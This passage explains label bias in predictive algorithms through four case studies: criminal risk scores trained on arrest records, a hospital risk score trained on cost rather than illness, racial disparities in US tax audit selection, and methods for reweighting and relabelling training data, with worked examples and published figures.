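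That evidence differs by crime. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which the concentration of police led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people delivering them. In the 16-state data on violence, however, police agencies with larger shares of Black offenders tended to have more crime and more officers per resident but lower arrest rates. A district can thus have many arrests because it has many crimes, even if each offender is less likely to be caught. An arrest record from such a district would suggest more past offending than the same record from a district where offenders are more likely to be caught, so location could be worth keeping as a predictor. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues define a high-policing area by its number of arrests, which cannot distinguish this district from one where police catch a larger share of offenders.

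The theorem also gives no practical way to choose among hundreds of features. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) propose using only criteria that experts consider relevant to the true outcome. They added an artificial advantage for men to the admissions scores of 1,112 applications to a master's programme. A standard numerical summary of the application texts revealed gender with an AUC of 0.996, and when the advantage was largest, a model trained on that summary admitted almost no women. Models based on the experts' criteria reduced the disparities and selected stronger applicants. In a court, though, experts would probably list past arrests among the relevant criteria, so the model would still use the distorted record.

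### Modelling the error instead

Dropping the neighbourhood leaves part of the problem in place, because people with equal records get equal scores even if some of them committed fewer offences. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) keeps the neighbourhood and uses it to correct the arrest records. Its measurement model treats behaviour as unobserved, specifies how behaviour and policing produce arrests, and infers behaviour from the arrests. The method is Bayesian, so each unknown number starts with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible, and the data then update it.

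They tested this model on the simulated arrest data from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues. It predicted behaviour better than the simple and complex models at every value of β they tried, and about as well as a model trained on the true behaviour. Unlike the simple and complex models, it made errors that were unrelated to neighbourhood.

This success depended on information that arrest data don't contain. The same data could arise because heavily policed areas have more crime or merely because they have more police. The researchers therefore gave the model priors centred on the true values of β and γ, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, and assumed that they knew how much behaviour varies. When they supplied wrong values instead, predictions became less accurate, and errors in β also brought back the neighbourhood bias. Mikhaeil and colleagues concede that it may be unrealistic to expect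 such knowledge about crime. A developer who lacks it can at least vary the assumptions and see how much the predictions change, which is harder with a standard model because its assumptions are unstated.

For diabetes, outside data are available on how many cases go undiagnosed. One study estimated that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. At those rates, a true risk of 20% would appear in diagnosis records as about 14% for uninsured people and 17% for insured people. The measurement model assumes that people are diagnosed once their illness passes a certain severity, and that this threshold is higher for people without insurance. Mikhaeil and colleagues set the thresholds using the published estimates, then checked the model's predictions against blood sugar measurements. The model was well calibrated for both groups and more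 accurate than ordinary models trained on diagnoses, whether or not those models used insurance status as an input.

Crime has no equivalent of the blood test. In their study of violent arrests, Fogliato and colleagues explain that police incident data do not identify offenders over time, so the data can't be used to count how many offences a person has committed. Victim surveys can add offences that nobody reported. Studies that ask people about their own offending come closest to the true outcome, but they mostly cover young people in a few places, and applying their results to a county's adult defendants would require another assumption.

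## A hospital risk score: replacing cost with illness as the label

Unlike police records, hospital records often contain both a convenient proxy for the true outcome and a measure closer to it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses such records to examine a commercial score that helps US hospitals choose patients for extra care. The developers had trained the score to predict how much each patient would cost, but the records also showed how ill the patients were.

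### Who got extra help

The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Because that benefit is hard to predict, hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers commonly use future cost as a proxy for need. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year.

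The study followed primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white, and all had insurance. The score used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked primary care doctors to consider the programme for patients who scored above the 55th.

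At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, a difference that earlier research links to 7.6% higher mortality.

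A check for demographic parity would have missed this problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the score flagged roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. But Black patients were also sicker overall, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2 for white patients, so the higher rate did not mean that the score favored them.

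### Calibrated for cost but not for health

The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who tested the score's calibration against cost, its label, would have found little wrong. The industry did judge these tools by cost, and the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used ones on how accurately they predicted it.

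But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 among those with the same specific conditions.

Suppose care costs $2,000 per condition for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, and a programme enrols everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. Even if every prediction is exactly right, a white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. A more accurate cost model would therefore not fix the problem.

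Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of it can't explain the spending gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may have trouble getting to care because of transport, jobs or children. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients distrust the health system. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, those with a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, as one might expect if they were getting treatment later.

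### From 17.7% to 46.5%

To estimate how many Black patients the score kept out of the programme, the researchers simulated a series of swaps:

1. Take a white patient above the cut-off and a Black patient below it.
2. If the Black patient has more chronic conditions, give them the white patient's place.
3. Repeat until the patients at the margin are equally ill.

At the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

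The simulated share measures the disparity, and a better score would probably not produce the same share. The simulation compares patients by the conditions they turned out to have, but a hospital has to predict those conditions when it enrols patients. It also moves places only from white patients to Black patients, even when a white patient below the cut-off is sicker than a Black patient above it.

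### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own in the same way, without using race, and changed only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

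| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The new group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending but about 40% more of the chronic conditions. It accounted for almost as much of the avoidable spending, which matters because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies. For a hospital that wants to help the sickest patients, most of the lost accuracy is therefore in predicting the wrong outcome. An insurer forecasting its bills would still do better with total cost.

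The avoidable-cost model is a reasonable compromise for a programme with both aims. It found more avoidable spending than either of the others, and more illness than the total-cost model.

### The company's response

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, without changing the features or training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

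They planned to include such improvements in a later version of the product. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021) reports a talk in which Obermeyer said he and his colleagues had found similar results with other partners, in and outside health care.

The study did not name the product, but New York's insurance and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro, a program from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. In October 2019 they wrote to UnitedHealth Group and, according to Government Technology, told it to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the company's reply that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". The company added that hospitals should use the score as only one of many pieces of information,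 and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most.

The first point is true but does not answer the criticism. On the second, the study's enrolment data show that doctors' judgement corrected little of the disparity in practice. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, which is not significantly different. If doctors had instead picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, 26.9% would have been Black, and the programme would have reached 6.4% of all active chronic conditions instead of 3.3%. However, enrolment also depended on administrative rules that the simulations left out, so doctors were not entirely free to choose.

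An industry analyst told Fierce Healthcare that the study covered only one medical centre, and that good practice is to combine cost with other information. The manufacturer's national replication largely resolves the first objection, at least for the scores. The second point is close to what the researchers recommended.

### If cost is the only label available

Some developers have spending data but no good measure of health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, whose theorem explains when dropping a feature helps, tested dropping features on a synthetic version of the hospital data. Obermeyer and colleagues had released this version, which imitates the statistical patterns of the original without revealing any patient's records. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future spending, one on 150 features and the other on the 128 that remained after they removed past spending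 and demographic features such as age, sex and race.

They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size they tried, and enrolled more Black patients. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects access to care, so leaving it out makes the model's predictions depend more on illness. A developer can leave out past spending without having a health label for training, but would need one to confirm that the change had worked.

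Adding race to the features of a model that predicts cost can widen the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score. In Broward County, including sex in the risk estimate would have corrected scores that overstated women's risk of rearrest. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) tried the same kind of correction for race on the synthetic hospital data. The cost model without race was miscalibrated, because white patients at the 55th percentile cost more than Black patients. Adding race made the costs equal there, which would have looked like an improvement to an auditor who checked only the cost label, but it widened the gap in chronic conditions. A model that knows a patient's race can learn that Black patients cost less than white patients with similar records, so it lowers Black patients' scores.

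Another option is to keep the cost label but adjust it for unequal access. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, studied the formula that Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, uses to pay private health plans, which predicts each member's spending from age, sex and diagnoses. In their data on 4.4 million people, Black and white beneficiaries both averaged 1.4 diagnosed conditions, but Medicare spent an average of $7,734 on Black beneficiaries and $8,557 on white beneficiaries. Compared with actual spending, a formula like Medicare's already overpaid for Black beneficiaries by $691.

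Reitsma and colleagues estimated what Medicare would spend if other groups used care as white beneficiaries do. Based on this estimate, they raised payments by $518 for each Black beneficiary and by $300 to $604 for members of three other minority groups. They tried both constraining the payment formula during training and adding a flat amount afterwards. With either method, the share of variation in spending that the formula explained fell by less than 0.1 percentage points from 12.7%. However, the extra money would go to the plans, which might not spend it on the patients it was meant for. The estimate also compares people with equal numbers of diagnosed conditions, so it leaves out any illness that doctors have missed.

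### When diagnoses are missing too

The hospital study's remedy, a count of chronic conditions, has the same weakness. The count comes from diagnosis codes, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed. Black patients in the study averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.9, although the Black patients were sicker.

We can't tell from the 84% reduction how much this matters, because the researchers measured it in recorded conditions. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the original disparity was larger than it appeared and some of it remains after the change. The new label is probably still better than cost, because it removes the effect of unequal spending on diagnosed illnesses. The blood pressure readings and laboratory results also support the finding that Black patients were sicker at the same score. These measures depend less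 on a doctor's judgement, though they exist only for people who had the tests.

Mhasawade and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs at least one unbiased label to expose a biased one, and they assume that chronic conditions are unbiased. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, propose a test that compares labels using a small sample. They train a network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, and estimate how much data it needs for each group. If the network needs very different amounts of data for the Black and white patients whom a label marks as high-risk, the label may be selecting different kinds of patients from each group.

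With 1,024 patients from the hospital data, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when it was chronic conditions. Among low-risk patients, the estimates differed between the groups under every label, though the difference was smallest with chronic conditions. This is an easy way to discover that cost is a poor label, but it can't detect undiagnosed illness.

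Some hospitals predict events instead of costs or diagnoses. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, audited a score at UC Davis Health in California that predicts unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits. Among 114,311 patients, the score understated the risk of hospitalisation for Black and Hispanic patients relative to white patients, and for people in the least healthy neighbourhoods relative to those in the healthiest. Above the cut-off for outreach, 34% of Black patients and 20% of white patients had an unplanned stay. UC Davis had set the cut-off according to how many patients its staff could contact. It kept the cut-off but changed its outreach, for example by calling people at different times.

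Changing the label therefore does not guarantee calibration, even for the new label. Hospital visits also depend on access to care, but the direction of the error is harder to guess. People without a regular doctor may use emergency rooms more than others who are equally ill, while people who can't easily reach a hospital may use them less.

In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the missing diagnoses. They note that about 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure are undiagnosed. Their method is for diseases that get worse over time, and it uses the stage at which doctors find them. If doctors find most of a group's cases late, they have probably been missing the early ones.

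The method uses a hidden Markov model, in which each person's disease advances through stages that only occasional tests reveal. The model estimates how quickly people fall ill and how often doctors test each group. It then estimates who would have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as the best-monitored group. The researchers use these estimates to fill in some of the missing diagnoses, then train an ordinary prediction model on the updated data.

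The researchers applied this correction to chronic kidney disease in UK health records, where people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of receiving a particular urine test in any six months. A standard model predicted too few cases among people without diabetes. If they had been tested at the same rate as people with diabetes, there would have been an estimated 1.55 diagnoses for every one the model predicted. The correction brought that ratio to 1.01. Nobody can observe what equal testing would have found, so this result depends on whether the model used to estimate it is right. In simulations, where the researchers knew the truth, the ratio improved from 1.34 to 1.02.

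The method assumes that advanced disease is equally likely to lead to a test in every group. The simulations did not relax this assumption, though when they relaxed several others, the corrected model stayed better calibrated than the standard one. The method may fail for people who avoid hospitals even when very ill, because the model would count some of their missed cases as healthy. A hospital could check for this by testing a random sample of patients, including those no doctor would have thought to test.

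## US tax audits: random checks and the choice of what to predict

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, mostly audits returns that look suspicious, but each year it also audits thousands chosen at random. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) used both kinds of audit to find out why the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others, even though it does not record race. The team, which included Treasury and IRS economists, had data on about 148 million tax returns for 2014, 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns, and nearly 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

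### What past audits leave out

The IRS learns whether people underreported their tax only if it audits them, so its records have selective labels. These labels can mislead a program trained on past audits even when every audit result is correct. Learning from audited returns is safe only if auditors have checked some returns of every kind and, among returns that match on the data the program uses, the audited ones resemble the rest.

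Suppose one in five restaurants and one in five builders underreport their tax. The agency audits 100 restaurants after tip-offs from former employees and finds errors in 60. It also audits 100 builders at random and finds errors in 20. A model trained on these results, with data on each taxpayer's trade but not the tip-offs, will learn that restaurants are three times as risky as builders. If the agency has never audited a florist, the model has no data on florists. Models trained on past welfare investigations have the same weakness.

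Ordinary audits also tend to cover only a few items. Many concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a benefit for low- and middle-income workers that depends on their income and number of children. It was worth up to $6,143 in 2014. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any amount above the tax a person owes. An auditor who writes to ask whether a child lives with the taxpayer may never look at the business accounts, and the record will then show no business error.

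The random audits avoid both problems. The IRS selects returns at random, and examiners go through each one almost line by line. The agency samples some kinds of return more heavily than others, but it sets the sampling rates itself, so reweighting needs no assumption about bias here. If it audits one in 2,000 returns of one kind and one in 20,000 of another, each audited return of the second kind should count ten times as much.

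Labels from random audits are expensive. An ordinary audit of an EITC claimant without substantial business income costs the IRS about $23 in staff time, while a random audit of a similar claimant costs about $264. For claimants with business receipts above $25,000, the figures are $370 and $1,111. Even an ordinary mail audit takes an estimated 30 hours of the taxpayer's time, and random selection puts that burden on many people who made no mistake. Only about 2% of the audits of 2014 returns were random. Random audits also miss some hidden income, but mostly among the very rich, so this matters little in a study of EITC claimants.

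### Estimating race from names and addresses

The researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from three clues: first name, surname and neighbourhood. The calculation starts with the odds for the whole population and multiplies them by a ratio for each clue:

odds of being Black = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

Each ratio compares how common the clue is among Black people with how common it is among everyone else. About 12% of Americans are Black, which gives odds of 0.136. If a taxpayer's first name is twice as common among Black people, the surname three times as common and the neighbourhood four times as common, the odds become 0.136 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 3.3, a probability of 77%. The formula assumes that the clues are independent among people of the same race, which is probably false, but the estimates were reasonably close to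 the race people gave on voter registration forms in North Carolina.

These probabilities do not determine the audit rate for each race. Suppose one area is 20% Black and has an audit rate of 1.4%, and another area of the same size is 80% Black and has a rate of 2.6%. Two extreme explanations fit these figures:

- Only the area matters, so neighbours face the same risk whatever their race. The audit rate is then 2.36% for Black taxpayers and 1.64% for others, a gap of 0.72 percentage points.
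- Only race matters, so Black taxpayers face the same risk in both areas, as do other taxpayers. The rates must then be 3% and 1%, a gap of 2 points.

If both matter and have effects in the same direction, the true gap lies between 0.72 and 2 points. Elzayn and colleagues used two methods to calculate the equivalents of these extremes. The first counts each taxpayer as partly Black and partly non-Black, in proportion to the estimated probability that the taxpayer is Black. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against that probability and takes the line's values at 0 and 1.

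The North Carolina data supported treating the two results as bounds. Black taxpayers there were audited more often than other people with the same estimated probability of being Black. Within each race, people with a higher estimated probability were also audited more often. Both patterns held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants, but the second was unclear among people who did not claim the credit.

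For 2014, the first method gives national audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. The second gives 1.71% and 0.36%. The IRS therefore audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

Black taxpayers may be audited more often partly because they are more likely to claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), and the IRS audits EITC claimants more than four times as often as other people. In the main estimate, this explains only about a fifth of the gap in audit rates, and at least 70% comes from unequal audit rates among claimants. Other ways of dividing the gap put the second share between 32% and 83%. The method behind the main estimate gives audit rates of 2.99% for Black claimants and 1.04% for other claimants. Deliberate discrimination is an unlikely cause, because software automatically selects most of the EITC returns that are audited, and race is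 not one of its inputs.

The amounts that people underreport do not explain the difference either. The random audits show how common each level of underreporting is in each group, and the ordinary audits show how many people at each level the IRS caught. Combining the two gives each group's audit rate at each level, and Black claimants had the higher rate at every level.

### Ranking returns by different amounts

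The researchers then tested other ways of choosing whom to audit. They treated the EITC claimants in the random sample as the whole population, ranked them in four ways, and selected the top 1.45% from each ranking, matching the actual audit rate. Two rankings used total underreported tax from any source, and two used only overclaimed refundable credits, meaning the EITC and two similar credits. For each of these amounts, one ranking used the true value, which no agency could know in advance, and the other used the prediction of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

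| Basis for selection | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection, 2014 | 2.99% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Audit selection picks Black claimants more often when it targets credits and less often when it targets total tax. The IRS's actual selection closely resembles the ranking by predicted credits. Its main tool for choosing EITC audits, the Dependent Database, is also meant to find people who are ineligible for the credits they claim. Some of the researchers saw how the selection works but could not publish the details, so the public evidence that the choice of target causes the disparity consists of this resemblance and official descriptions of the program.

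The choice between the two targets affects which errors rank highest. Suppose one person claims an ineligible child and receives $3,000 too much in credits. Another hides most of the profits of a business, wrongly receives the same $3,000, and also avoids $15,000 in income tax. A program that counts only credits ranks them equally, while a program that counts all tax ranks the second person far higher. Hidden income, unlike overclaimed credits, has no maximum.

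The random audits show that these errors are unevenly distributed among EITC claimants.

| Share of claimants with the error | Black | Non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| At least one child or other dependant claimed wrongly | 26.6% | 16.3% |
| Any underreported business income | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Underreported business income in the top 1% of such amounts | 0.05% | 0.21% |

Many of the incorrect claims for children may result more from the rules and people's family structures than from dishonesty. A person who helps raise an unmarried partner's child generally cannot claim that child, and marriage rates are lower among Black Americans.

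Which group has the higher base rate depends on the outcome chosen. The rankings by true amounts select the 1.45% of claimants with the largest amounts, so each group's audit rate under them is also its base rate. Black claimants are 1.9 times as likely as others to be among the largest overclaimers of credits, but less than half as likely to be among the largest underreporters of tax. Equalising audit rates would therefore move audits away from Black claimants if the target were overclaimed credits, and towards them if it were underreported tax.

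In the hospital study, cost was a poor proxy for illness, and patients' records helped to show this. Here both outcomes are real losses to the government, and the random audits measure both, so the IRS cannot decide which loss to pursue by collecting more accurate data.

Even for the same kind of loss, the form of the label affects who is audited. The researchers trained models to predict whether a person had underreported at least $100, instead of how much. This change led to relatively more audits of Black claimants when the label was based on total tax, and relatively fewer when it was based on overclaimed credits.

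### Fathers missing from the records

The choice of target explains only part of the disparity. Ranking claimants by the credits they truly overclaimed gives Black claimants an audit rate 1.08 percentage points higher than that of other claimants. Ranking them by predicted overclaims raises the gap to 1.75 points, close to the actual gap of 1.95.

One possible cause of the disparity is the quality of the features. The Dependent Database uses birth records to check whether a taxpayer is related to a child. Among EITC returns that claim children, the father's Social Security number is missing for 54% of those filed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those filed by others. The mother's is missing for about 15% in both groups. Without the father's number, the database can fail to link him to his child, so it is less able to confirm honest claims by Black fathers. The audit rates fit this explanation.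 Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023), using figures from an earlier version of the study, reports that the IRS audited 7.7% of single Black men who claimed the EITC with dependants, compared with 3.5% of their non-Black counterparts.

The error rates are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among claimants whose claims were correct, the IRS's indicator for wrongly claimed children flagged 5% of Black claimants and 3% of others. Among those whose claims were wrong, it missed 76% of Black claimants and 84% of others. As in Broward County, unequal base rates alone could produce gaps like these.

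Elzayn and colleagues also took the 20 features that mattered most to their own credit model and removed the six most unevenly distributed by race. At the actual audit rate, the smaller model detected about as much underreporting with a substantially smaller disparity. A feature can improve predictions for claimants in general without helping to order the few at the top of the ranking, the only ones the IRS will audit. The researchers do not conclude that the IRS could drop the same six features, because their model only approximates the agency's.

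### The price of a different target

Changing what the model predicts would change auditors' work. The table compares the two prediction models for the same number of audited claimants.

| | Predicted overclaimed credits | Predicted total underreporting |
|---|---|---|
| Audited returns with substantial business income | 3% | 93% |
| Yearly cost, using staff time for ordinary audits | $13 million | $134 million |
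| Yearly cost, using staff time for random audits | $113 million | $408 million |
| Underreporting detected per year | $2.3 billion | $4.1 billion |

The extra $1.8 billion is several times the extra expense under either cost estimate. But that figure is the tax auditors would say people owe, before any appeals and without subtracting debts that go unpaid. These audits also need more experienced examiners, so in the short term the IRS would probably have to do fewer EITC audits. When the researchers kept the number of audits of business returns at its actual level, targeting total tax selected more Black claimants than it did without that constraint, though still fewer than the IRS did.

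The IRS has practical reasons to concentrate on credits. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* notes that the IRS can check them cheaply by mail because each audit usually covers only one or two issues. The agency estimated that it wrongly paid out $21.4 billion in refundable credits in the 2024 fiscal year. About two thirds of EITC audits happen before the IRS sends the refund, and holding back a payment is easier than collecting a debt from someone who has spent the money.

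Political pressure is another reason. The high audit rate for the EITC dates from a 1997 deal in which the Clinton administration accepted stricter enforcement to preserve the credit's funding. Federal law also requires agencies to measure improper payments. In *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection*, Bryant and Huang argue that the reporting rules draw far more attention to refundable credits than to much larger sources of lost tax. The rules require some random audits of EITC returns, but Elzayn and colleagues say Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize credits over other errors when it chooses ordinary audits.

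Mail audits may also be less productive than they look. If a taxpayer does not reply, the IRS generally disallows the claim, even though the person may have been eligible. IRS research found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply. Financial Planning's *IRS tax audits may show unintended racial, ethnic bias* explains that because the IRS uses past results to plan audits, it may keep choosing the kinds of return whose filers tend not to reply, instead of those with confirmed errors. Counting a missing reply as an error adds label bias to the problem of selective labels, and choosing people at random would not remove that bias if the IRS still counted missing replies this way.

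### What the IRS changed

The working paper appeared in January 2023. In May, IRS Commissioner Werfel wrote that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the paper's findings. In September, the IRS (2023) said that internal work had validated the general findings and that it had begun to change how it selected EITC cases.

The largest visible change was in the number of audits. TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for taxes, says that the division responsible for most EITC audits started 86,521 in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 the year before. The division's other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107.

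A cut like this narrows the gap across all taxpayers even if the IRS doesn't change how it picks among claimants. If the IRS had cut EITC audits evenly by 53% from their 2014 level, it would have audited 1.4% of Black claimants and 0.5% of others, leaving the ratio among claimants at 2.9. Across all taxpayers, the ratio would have fallen from 2.9 to about 2.2, because EITC audits would have made up less of the total.

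The IRS also changed how it selects returns, introducing a new scoring model in 2024 and working with the Social Security Administration to fill in parents' missing Social Security numbers. This helped mainly with mothers; data on fathers remained incomplete, especially for Black and Hispanic fathers. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS had been taking a fixed number of cases from a stream of returns that changed over the filing season. It now adjusts its selections to pick the most productive cases.

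In August 2024 the IRS began a trial that tests the study's main suggestion, using a model to select EITC returns for audits of business expenses. It also planned to try a machine learning model that could replace the Dependent Database's rules. TIGTA criticised the agency for setting no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, and the IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found in *Tax Enforcement* (2024) that the IRS's regular reviews of the Dependent Database did not consider possible unintended bias in its data and assumptions.

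CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025* reports that the IRS's audit and collections staff shrank from 27,217 in the 2024 fiscal year to 17,517 in January 2026, and that new audits of individuals fell by 30% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years. The research division that estimates taxpayers' race for the agency lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

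The IRS's *Compliance presence*, which covers the 2025 fiscal year, lists random sampling among the agency's methods, so the agency can still measure errors without selective labels. It is unclear whether the racial gap among EITC claimants has narrowed. Kiplinger expects the smaller agency to go after easy targets, including refundable credits.

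## Census and credit records: reweighting and relabelling the training data

The IRS can audit people at random, and a hospital can look up how ill its patients are. A bank with records of past loans, or an employer with records of past hiring decisions, often has no random sample and no better label. If the bank or employer believes the recorded gap between two groups is wrong, or that the law forbids acting on it, it can still alter the training data using the columns it already has.

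*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes several ways to reweight or relabel training data. The software toolkit AIF360 includes the paper's weighting method, and the city of Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model for checking welfare applications.

### Evening out the counts

Suppose a bank has records of 100 past customers, 50 in group A and 50 in group B. It labelled 30 customers in group A and 10 in group B as good credit risks. Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the difference between the two groups' shares of good labels, here 60% minus 20%, or 40 percentage points. They want to reduce this difference to zero without changing the overall share of good labels, because a bank may have a limited number of loans to give.

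Their reweighting method gives every customer the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is the share of customers who would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. Half the customers are in group A and 40% have a good label, so the expected share of group A customers with good labels is 20%. The actual share is 30%, so their weight is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

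| | Group A, good | Group A, bad | Group B, good | Group B, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers on file | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Expected if group and label were unrelated | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Weight | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |

After weighting, each group counts as 20 good risks and 30 bad ones. Nobody's label has changed.

Their relabelling method, which they call "massaging", reaches the same counts by editing the labels:

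1. Train an ordinary classifier on the file and use it to score every customer.
2. Calculate how many labels to change in each group: the gap times the two group sizes, divided by the total. Here that is 0.4 × 50 × 50 / 100 = 10.
3. In group B, change the ten highest-scoring bad labels to good.
4. In group A, change the ten lowest-scoring good labels to bad.
5. Train the final classifier on the edited file.

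Relabelling customers near the decision boundary limits the loss of accuracy. It also plausibly targets discrimination where it occurs, since a loan officer's prejudice may matter most in close calls. But the scores come from a classifier trained on the suspect labels. If the bank turned down nearly everyone in group B who was self-employed, those customers will have low scores, and the method will promote others instead. Favier and colleagues point out that undoing label bias requires changing the right people's labels, and that changing the wrong ones can take the data even further from the truth.

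Some training programs can't use weights, so Kamiran and Calders also offer two ways of resampling the file. Uniform sampling draws 20, 30, 20 and 30 customers at random from the four cells. Preferential sampling uses the scores to choose borderline cases. In group A it would drop the ten good risks with the lowest scores and duplicate the ten bad risks with the highest. In group B it would duplicate all ten good risks and drop the ten bad risks with the highest scores.

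If a classifier knows each customer's group and estimates risk well, the weights multiply its odds of a good label by 0.67/1.5, or 0.44, in group A and by 2/0.75, or 2.67, in group B. With a cut-off of one half, a customer then needs a chance of a good label in the unweighted data above 69% to get a loan in group A, and above 27% in group B.

When people are missing from the data, as in the clinic example, multiplying the odds by a constant is the right form of correction, but the resulting probabilities may still be too high or too low. With the clinic's recorded rates of 20% in group A and 10% in group B, the weights would multiply group A's odds by 0.71 and group B's by 1.59. The ratio of the second multiplier to the first is 9/4. If ill members of group B never registered, that is exactly the correction the clinic needs, but it should multiply group B's odds by the full 9/4 and leave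 group A's unchanged.

### Results on census records

Kamiran and Calders tested their methods on Adult, a US census extract labelled by whether income exceeds $50,000. They also used 60,420 records from the 2001 Dutch census, labelled by whether the person had a high-level occupation, and crime figures for 1,994 US communities. They altered only the training data and measured the results on unaltered records.

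On the Adult census dataset, a decision tree predicted a high income for men 16.5 percentage points more often than for women. Deleting the sex column left the gap at 16.7 points. Preferential sampling cut it to 3.3 points, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. For a classifier that assigns the majority label among the seven most similar training cases, preferential sampling cut the gap from 17.9 points to 0.1.

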